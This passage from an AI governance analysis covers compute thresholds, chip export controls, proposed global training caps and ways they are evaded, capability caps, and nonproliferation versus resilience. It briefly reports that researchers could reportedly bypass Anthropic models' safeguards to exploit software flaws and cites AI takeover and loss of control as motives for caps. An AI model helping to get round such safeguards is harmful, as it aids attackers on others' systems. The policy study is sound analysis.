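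The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can examine models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It could therefore keep a model off the European market, but not solely because the model was trained with a large amount of compute. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect a week before enforcement began, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI such as biometrics, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The threshold for general-purpose models is still 10²⁵ in the text on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu.

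The US Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and to share their safety test results. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

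The Californian bill SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, would in its final form have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The price condition would have gradually weakened the law. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost $200 million in 2024 and hardware prices kept falling 1.3-fold a year, the same run would have cost less than $100 million by 2027, and the law would no longer have applied to it.

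California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, keeps the 10²⁶ compute threshold but drops the price condition. It reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A small company that cheaply reproduced a dangerous capability would escape California's heaviest duties because it would fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds.

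### Why regulators chose compute

Compute gives regulators a way to identify potentially dangerous models before they exist, because developers have to reserve chips and so know roughly how much compute they will use. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 4,100 A100s running at full speed for 90 days, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals say that training takes so much planning that developers should know they will cross the threshold before they finish the model.

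Compute also tracks ability reasonably well among models built by the same methods, so a developer who uses less compute to evade a threshold will usually get a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts students and small companies. In 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros.

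Ansari finds that regulators have relied on developers to report their own compute use and have no independent technical means of checking the figures. A cloud company could in principle confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods. But a developer could split a training run between several cloud companies, and none of them would see the total.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

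The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is an unreliable guide to risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks what the thresholds are for, but they accept that compute is a crude proxy. Some models trained with a lot of compute may be harmless, and some trained with little may be dangerous, as the biological tools mentioned earlier show.

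It is hard to decide which compute should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. These improvements usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case the two knew of among general models. They recommended not counting this compute, partly because it was small and because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. The AI Act's recitals do count it, along with the compute used to produce artificial training data.

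The choice matters more now that developers rely more on post-training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main training run and another 4 × 10²⁴ on teaching the model to reason. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ by the European method, so the presumption applies, but the model falls below the threshold by Heim and Koessler's method. The European method seems better suited to current models, though it requires developers to keep records of many stages of training.

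Neither method counts compute used after training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses how policy would have to change if developers improved performance by letting models compute longer on each answer instead of training larger models. He distinguishes inference during training, which developers use to improve the next model, from inference during deployment, which helps with the user's task. The European count can include the first kind, because it covers compute used to generate artificial training data, but it leaves out the second.

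Raising or lowering the training threshold would not close this gap. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 40 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning. That may be enough to solve a problem the model fails when it answers immediately, but it is less than a hundred-millionth of 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary computing.

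The price of long reasoning, such as o3's $3,000 per task, limits who can use a new ability until prices fall. The European and Californian rules don't directly track this limit, because they measure how much compute a developer used rather than what users can afford.

### Models below every threshold

*Small models, big threats* examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which can run on consumer devices. It uses the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks. The model size needed to reach an average score of 35% fell to about a tenth in a year, though according to the paper, some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

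The paper then estimates how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need to run such models. It takes real campaigns, including a disinformation operation around the Brexit referendum and an email fraud that cost companies millions of dollars, and divides each into tasks such as writing posts, making images and cloning voices. It measures the compute for each task on an Nvidia V100, an older chip that American export controls don't cover. Most of the campaigns could run on a single V100 or a powerful Apple desktop. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would meet even the highest estimates.

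These figures show that the campaigns are affordable but don't establish that they would succeed. The paper acknowledges that nobody has fully established whether models of this size are good enough for all of them. Most of the examples are also frauds or propaganda, which provide little evidence about whether a small model could help someone make a pathogen.

Lowering the thresholds would be a poor remedy even if the small models do work. The paper measured several legitimate uses in the same way, including transcribing calls for a customer service centre, predicting protein structures and training a spam filter. All of them needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop these uses.

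### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Thresholds also fail to cover a capability that once took a lot of compute to train but now takes little. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The table applies three of the efficiency rates from the section on measured prices to this example.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the capability needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute it needs after three years |
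|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The first developer to build such a model would come under the European rules. On most estimates, another developer could build an equivalent model within one to two years using less compute than the European threshold. The capability would escape the Californian and New York thresholds almost at once, because any improvement in efficiency would bring the compute needed below 10²⁶ operations. At the fastest estimated rate of efficiency improvement, regulators who wanted to keep covering the capability for three years would have to monitor training runs that sixteen high-end chips could finish in just over a week.

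By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 has already come close to GPT-5's general ability with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still classify such a model by decision, but it would first have to notice and assess it. If the developer had already published the weights, the decision would come too late to restrict access to them.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics mistake their purpose. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine. They think tests of each model should then determine what protection it needs, and other laws should deal with dangerous models that need little compute. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, and think any law that uses one needs a way to update it.

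The threshold works well for identifying frontier models. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leading models will use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time the capability in the table requires only 10²⁵, assuming the slowest rate, so regulators could easily find them. A developer that builds something more dangerous than anything before it will probably be well above the threshold. If regulators are instead targeting a fixed capability, the threshold gives them early warning but stops helping them track the capability as it spreads.

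### Whether to raise or lower the number

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the regulator wants to track. If the aim is to track the most capable models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow, or the rule will cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. A regulator tracking one dangerous capability should instead lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and will then have to supervise many more developers, most of them harmless.

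Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Act contains no formula for the adjustment and leaves the Commission to decide whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Better algorithms would justify a lower threshold if the aim were to keep covering models of the same ability. But the Commission has explained that the threshold should single out the most advanced models, which suggests a higher one.

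Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise or lower the threshold. Regulators can raise it if tests show that models just above it pose little danger. There is a case for lowering it if more people are trying to misuse AI, or if society is less able to cope with attacks. They also consider replacing compute with a direct measure of capability, but think capability is too hard to measure before training. Combining compute with later tests, or with the number of users, seems more practical, though there is no reliable way to count the users of a model that people run privately.

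### Export controls on chips

Governments use compute thresholds to learn about the models that developers in their markets build, and export controls on chips to try to stop foreign competitors from building similar ones. The United States tightened its 2022 export controls in October 2023, and they now cover chips above certain performance levels and the machines that make them. Ansari quotes one researcher who calls these rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

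The controls restrict sales, but they don't by themselves let officials check where a chip goes after it reaches the first buyer. A foreign company can also still rent computing abroad. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), remote access to cloud computing has become one of the easiest ways around the restrictions, and Congress was considering a bill to bring some of it under the controls. The institute also criticises the Trump administration for allowing sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, to China. It expects these sales to help China develop better frontier models and considers the licensing conditions hard to enforce.

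The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved with unlimited chips. For a rough estimate, suppose a shortage leaves a Chinese developer with a tenth of an American competitor's compute, and this supply stays constant. The developer can match the competitor's current model once efficiency has improved tenfold, which takes 2.1, 1.3 or 0.8 years at the rates in the table. The same shortage causes a shorter delay when methods improve faster. A developer can also shorten the delay by distilling the American model.

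The measured lag is at the short end of this range. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Two months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. These results show that chip controls have not kept Chinese developers years behind. The controls may still have lengthened the lag, or Chinese developers may have been about this far behind for other reasons.

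Toner's example of eight chips in a basement suggests that even an effective chip control would do little to stop ordinary criminals. Such a control is mainly useful for slowing a state or large company that wants the newest capabilities, or for limiting how many copies of a model it can run at once.

### Controls on models and on access to them

In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and exempted published weights. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, however much compute it took to train, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

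The second exemption in effect ended the control on a closed model once an open-weight model overtook it. By then a foreign buyer could get an equivalent for free, so restricting the closed model would only have hurt its developer. Epoch AI measured the frontier lag at four months in early 2026, and with that lag the control on a new frontier model would have ended after about four months. The former State Department official Chris McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration is not enforcing these controls.

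The same administration went much further in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter about Fable 5 and a more powerful related model, Mythos 5. The letter required a licence for any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, to use either model, even inside the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

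A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the department had previously held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The legal basis for the letter was therefore uncertain, and the government never published it as a rule.

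The letter responded to something the models could reportedly do, not to a compute threshold, which made it closer to a temporary capability cap on foreign access. It took effect immediately because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could turn them off. But it cut off defenders along with attackers, and it lasted less than three weeks. In mid-June Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and American officials could not switch off. An article in Lawfare cited the events of those weeks as further proof that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying its best models to others. Three weeks seems too short a period to prove that, but the events do show how differently the government can treat hosted and published models.

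By October the administration had a framework for reviewing new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In August, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* had criticised the government's voluntary review programme for apparently leaving out open-weight models. If the new framework has the same gap, it leaves out the models that officials could not restrict after release.

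### Where controls can work once weights are public

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint here is a step that users cannot easily avoid and that a government can supervise. Downloading the weights is a poor chokepoint because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

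Controlling downloads would have other drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to verify every user's identity, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little to prevent domestic misuse. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models.

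Large models still need hardware, and many people rent it. According to a September 2026 article in Lawfare, American officials have considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary has said sanctions are "on the table". Such measures could make the strongest open models less convenient and more expensive to use. They might stop a hacker who depends on an American cloud company, but probably not one who rents servers elsewhere or owns enough chips. Much of the burden would fall on legitimate American users, including those defending against hackers. The measures would also become less effective as capable models shrink, because people can run a small enough model on their own gaming card.

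Controls are most effective before a model is published, when one company still has the only copies. For the strongest open-weight models, that company is usually Chinese, so the Chinese government has more influence over their spread than the American government. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting transfers of model weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. At about the same time, President Xi publicly restated China's support for open-source AI.

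Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the proposed controls as a sign that Beijing wants the power to stop the outflow of open models, though it isn't using that power now. If it did, criminals in other countries and the defenders who rely on cheap Chinese models might both wait much longer for the next dangerous capability. Both groups would keep the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 they already had.

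## Policy studies of compute caps, capability caps and resilience

Current legal compute thresholds let developers train models of any size if they accept certain duties. Several research groups want stricter rules that would forbid very large training runs or particular abilities. Other researchers expect dangerous abilities to spread anyway and would rather use the time before then to prepare defences. No government has tried a global cap, so researchers can only reason about how one would work. Most people who have studied compute caps in detail also support them.

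### How a compute cap would work

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would set a ceiling on training compute, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP at first, and require chipmakers to build in hardware controls, such as a chip that stops working unless an authority renews its licence. A registry would track each chip from the factory to its owner, and export controls and production quotas would limit how many chips reached buyers outside the system. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a ceiling on compute to one based on tests of a model's abilities, because tests can only check for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

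Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed compute cap will go out of date as training methods improve, so they want a panel of experts to revise it regularly, using broad tests of ability. If the best permitted model took 10²⁵ FLOP and another developer matched it with 4 × 10²⁴, the panel could lower the cap to 4 × 10²⁴. But the panel would learn of the better method only after somebody had used it, and that developer could meanwhile have used its full allowance to train a more capable model. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and this delay is another reason for one.

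MIRI's technical governance team has written a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The team defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and believes it could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP and required approval and monitoring above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The halt could last for decades.

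MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the cap is well below the compute used for today's frontier models because nobody knows how much superintelligence would take. A training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars. The cap would therefore forbid runs that many ordinary companies could afford, whereas the European and American thresholds mainly affect rich developers.

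Under the draft agreement, people could keep using models from before the agreement, whatever their size, and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. Criminals could therefore still use GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The draft aims to stop anyone from building a far more capable system, and would do little about the capabilities of models that people can already download.

A third proposal, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), sets the training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. It also caps the speed at which anyone may run an AI system at 10²⁰ FLOP a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. A cluster at that speed would reach the training cap in about 116 days. Aguirre counts the compute used to train a teacher model towards the total of any model distilled from it, so a developer couldn't get around the cap by copying a larger model. But to apply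 this rule, a regulator would have to find out which teacher the developer had used. The cap is easier to monitor than MIRI's because few organisations could reach it, but it leaves much more room for a dangerous model below the limit.

### Why a fixed cap has to fall

If training becomes g times as efficient each year, a training run that uses a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. To hold capability constant, a compute cap that starts at K must fall to K/gᵗ after t years.

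The table applies this to MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s, and MIRI calculates that it would at first need 730 days to reach the cap. The last column gives the time until better methods let such a cluster train an equally capable model in 90 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after two years | Cap after five years | Years until 16 chips need only 90 days |
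|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (assumed, with research limits) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.0 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.7 |

Progress may not continue at 20-fold a year for five years, but if it did, the cap would shrink to what one H100 can compute in about five minutes, which no inspector could enforce. Even at threefold a year, small unmonitored clusters become a problem in about two years.

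The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, because progress can be sudden as well as steady. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary improvement. A new kind of AI might need far less compute than current models do. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only methods that existed before the agreement, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. MIRI's team thinks this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research.

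The team admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It may also be hard to do. As Barnett points out, researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let rivals inspect classified programmes. Interviews with human researchers would be of little use once AI systems could do the research themselves. The 1.3-fold rate in the table is only an illustration, and nobody knows how much such restrictions would slow progress.

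Like the legal thresholds, training caps leave out the compute used to run a model. Toby Ord warned in his essay for Forethought that long reasoning could therefore undermine such limits. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked this against benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference, though these two token counts differ only 14-fold.

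Either price would be affordable for a single important task. But the benefit of longer reasoning levelled off for models of every training size, and the smaller of two gpt-oss models generally gained less from it than the larger one on harder tasks. Long reasoning therefore weakens a training cap without making it useless. On these figures, a government worried about what a 10²⁵ FLOP model could do would have to cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP or lower.

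Ruiloba Portilla is more worried that developers will use long reasoning to write training data for the next model. The cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year, so producing such data is getting much cheaper. The benchmark data can't show whether developers are already improving their models this way. Aguirre's method of counting would include compute used to prepare fine-tuning data, but an inspector would need access to the developer's records to verify the count.

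### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap, who worked on the Pause Button proposal, later co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how such agreements could fail. It divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. Inspectors should be able to manage the first two even under a low cap, because they can cut the power to a monitored data centre as a last resort and only a handful of factories make advanced AI chips.

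Finding hidden chips is likely to fail first. A very large data centre stands out because of its cooling equipment and electricity use, but a small one looks like many other buildings. Developers can train increasingly capable models under a fixed compute cap, but if governments lower the cap to prevent this, they have to find smaller and smaller facilities.

Developers also no longer need to keep all their chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes new methods that greatly reduce how much data chips have to exchange during training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many volunteers contribute computers, and eventually there may be no central organisation, in which case a government would have nobody to order to stop a training run. Start-ups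 have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models scored worse than others of similar size.

Ansari reports a broader objection from a researcher named Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". Mueller argues that governments could control it only by controlling computer networks in general, which he or she considers unrealistic at best. Kryś and colleagues don't go that far. They argue that the new methods change where developers can train a model but don't reduce the total compute they need, so large owners of chips keep their advantage and export controls still matter. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Its author estimates that this would nearly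 double the cost of evasion.

These replies are more convincing for frontier models than for a capability that already takes little compute. Secretly training the world's most capable model would take a very large number of chips and many people to install and maintain them, any of whom might report it. A group that needed only a few dozen chips would leave far fewer traces.

### Acting before chips and methods spread

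Hidden chips are easier to find if tracking starts early. Once every new chip goes into a registry, the hidden stock can't grow much, and inspectors only have to find chips bought before then. This is one reason Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, wants governments to act now, even if they don't yet want to restrain AI.

Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily each loss could be reversed. A state that refuses inspections can later allow them, and AI companies can lose their political influence. Tracing chips that have already spread around the world is difficult but may be possible. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the discovery of a more efficient training method or the release of a dangerous model, because people can keep copies of both.

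Most of Barnett's recommendations are preparations that would not themselves stop a company from training a larger model. Governments would locate existing stocks of chips and require new chips to report their location. They would encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips, and would keep the equipment for making advanced chips in few countries. They would also pay for research on monitoring, make developers report dangerous abilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals.

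Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows how long they have to act. The same reasoning would have supported action in any recent year, and it doesn't determine how much a government should spend or how many controls it should accept. Barnett calls the costs relatively small but doesn't estimate them. A chip registry seems a modest burden for keeping the option open, since the most powerful chips belong mostly to large companies. Steering small buyers away from owning chips is a greater burden, because it would make universities and start-ups depend on a few cloud providers.

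### Governing only the frontier

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an agreement can work without a cap that keeps falling. They propose adding a second processor to each powerful AI chip, in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could prove to outsiders that the chip was following agreed rules, or block work that broke them.

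Their argument for governing only the frontier is a version of the leadership claim. Better algorithms usually help the largest training runs too, so those with the most compute should stay ahead and can use their more capable systems to develop countermeasures. If so, governments need to control only the "ever-moving frontier". They would not have to regulate ever smaller computers and could probably exempt gaming cards.

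Their argument implies that frontier AI must produce defences in time and that other people must install them. When performance on a task has a ceiling, as in guiding a novice through a known procedure, a better model may add little protection. Aarne and Petrie expect criminals with a few consumer chips to pose little threat because they wouldn't have the weights of powerful models. Since then, some developers have published the weights of models only months behind the frontier. An agreement covering every data centre might restrict those developers too, because they train on the same kinds of chips, but their governments would have to agree to it.

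Aarne and Petrie don't rule out that small amounts of compute could become dangerous. In that case, they would rely on police and intelligence agencies with their own AI tools, because too many consumer chips are already in circulation to recall. The proposal therefore suits the risks from the most powerful systems, including loss of control and a military race, better than the risk of misuse. Some versions would also let an authority shut down a particular user's chips, and anyone worried about concentrated power would want strict limits on who could do that.

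### Limits based on what a model can do

A capability cap would not need to fall as training became cheaper. A rule against releasing a model that can break into well-defended networks would apply equally whether the model cost a billion dollars or a thousand. Regulators would still have more work every year, because more developers could build such a model and someone would have to test each model.

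According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry guide, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks identify abilities that may create unacceptable risk unless the developer takes precautions. A threshold becomes a cap only if the developer or a regulator withholds the model or the ability.

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but rejects the idea because developers can only test a finished model, and by then it may be too late to contain it. This objection is serious if the danger is loss of control, since building the model may be enough to cause the disaster. It is weaker for misuse, because a developer can test a finished model and still keep it from criminals, as long as nobody steals it.

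A regulator can also combine the two kinds of limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty in which a compute threshold triggers audits, so inspectors know which developers to visit before a model is finished. The audits can then distinguish dangerous large models from harmless ones. But they would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, so this threshold would also have to fall if the treaty were meant to cover a fixed capability.

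OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra shows how a voluntary limit works. In August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model's hacking ability had reached "Critical", the level above "High" in its safety framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at that level on 1 September. The release began two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI confirmed the danger after it had built the model, which fits MIRI's objection, but it could still decide who used it.

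OpenAI's limit on Astra keeps the restricted functions scarce only until someone else offers them. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's browser test after about four months, and broader tests suggest a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability. If those lags hold, an open-weight model could match Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. OpenAI's refusals would still stop people who used Astra, but a criminal could download the open-weight model instead.

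A single competitor may end the scarcity sooner by releasing the capability. If each developer with the capability independently had a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all of them would do so would be 59% with five developers and 35% with ten. Cheaper training lets more developers reach the capability, which makes voluntary limits less reliable even if every company is as careful as before.

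Once an equivalent open model exists, the restriction may do more harm than good, because it keeps a useful tool from defenders who follow the rules. The Biden administration's control on model weights avoided this by exempting any closed model less powerful than the best open one. OpenAI's plan to widen access to Astra's cyber functions over time makes sense for the same reason. The limit will have been worthwhile if the chosen testers find flaws during the months of limited access and the owners of the affected systems fix them.

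### Nonproliferation or resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, sets out a plan to keep dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely. Toner summarises its three parts: governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks.

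Toner objects to the permanent goal because a government pursuing it would have to watch more and more people, but she doesn't oppose any of these measures in themselves. She would use the adaptation buffer to make attacks harder and less damaging. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the staff of power companies and hospitals, building AI defences into widely used software, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, she suggests DNA screening, vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

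Toner says governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by recognising earlier that it is coming. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI's ability to help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. The later trial in Boston found at most a modest benefit for novices, so that warning may have been early. Much of the preparation would still have been useful, since stockpiles and disease monitoring also help in a natural epidemic.

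Bernardi and colleagues similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controls on developers become less practical as the number of developers grows. They describe measures to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and remedy the damage. For example, if a gang planned to extort money from a hospital, police might arrest the gang before it attacked, updated software might keep it out, and backup records might let doctors keep working if it got in. They present such adaptation as a supplement to controls on AI.

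Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put more weight on liberty. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary", and so harder to justify, if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government's private letter to Anthropic in June 2026 arguably did all three. It responded to a reported ability, cut off ordinary customers and never became a published rule. The MIRI draft would do the first two, though governments could adopt it through normal treaty procedures. DNA screening also restricts some innocent buyers, but much more narrowly.

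They also expect the restrictions to grow. To stop a capability from spreading permanently, a government would have to control open-weight models, access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance how far they would let the restrictions go. If a country relied on such controls without preparing for their failure, one cheaper training method could expose it to the risks it had been trying to avoid.

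According to the MIRI draft, some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have it for a while first. On liberty, MIRI's team admits that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. But it argues that having no agreement would threaten freedom more, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and between one and ten people may control it.

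That last reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon. People who doubt this would see the draft as imposing monitoring now to prevent a danger that may never come. The point about attackers applies more widely, and supporters of resilience largely accept it. Toner says adaptation might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition.

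Toner excludes the risk of AI takeover from her argument, so someone could agree with her about hackers and still support a cap on frontier training. She thinks some advocates confuse the debate by talking about terrorists, which sounds respectable, when they are at least as worried about takeover. This makes them seem to want permanent controls on everyone's computers, when they may want only a delay of a year or two.

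### What a delay is worth

The two sides agree more about misuse than their labels suggest. Toner supports limited measures to delay the spread of a capability, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models closed at first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release and short restrictions on access could give defenders more time. Many of the nonproliferation advocates Toner has questioned also want to give defenders time, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want lasting controls.

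How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose an open-weight model will match a dangerous closed one in four months, and a government can delay it by another six. If organisations take six months on average to install a defence, with a constant chance of finishing at any moment, the delay raises the share protected when the open model arrives from 49% to 81%. If they take three years on average, as they might when building new vaccine factories, the share rises only from 11% to 24%, so most remain unprotected when the delay ends.

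These figures assume that the organisations start work at once. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they may not, because resilience requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies, companies and local institutions to work together, and the American government has done this badly. Restricting an AI company is much easier, because the executive branch can often act alone and the burden falls first on the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed only a letter to take Fable 5 away from its users, whereas a rural hospital needs to have technicians hired to install its updates.
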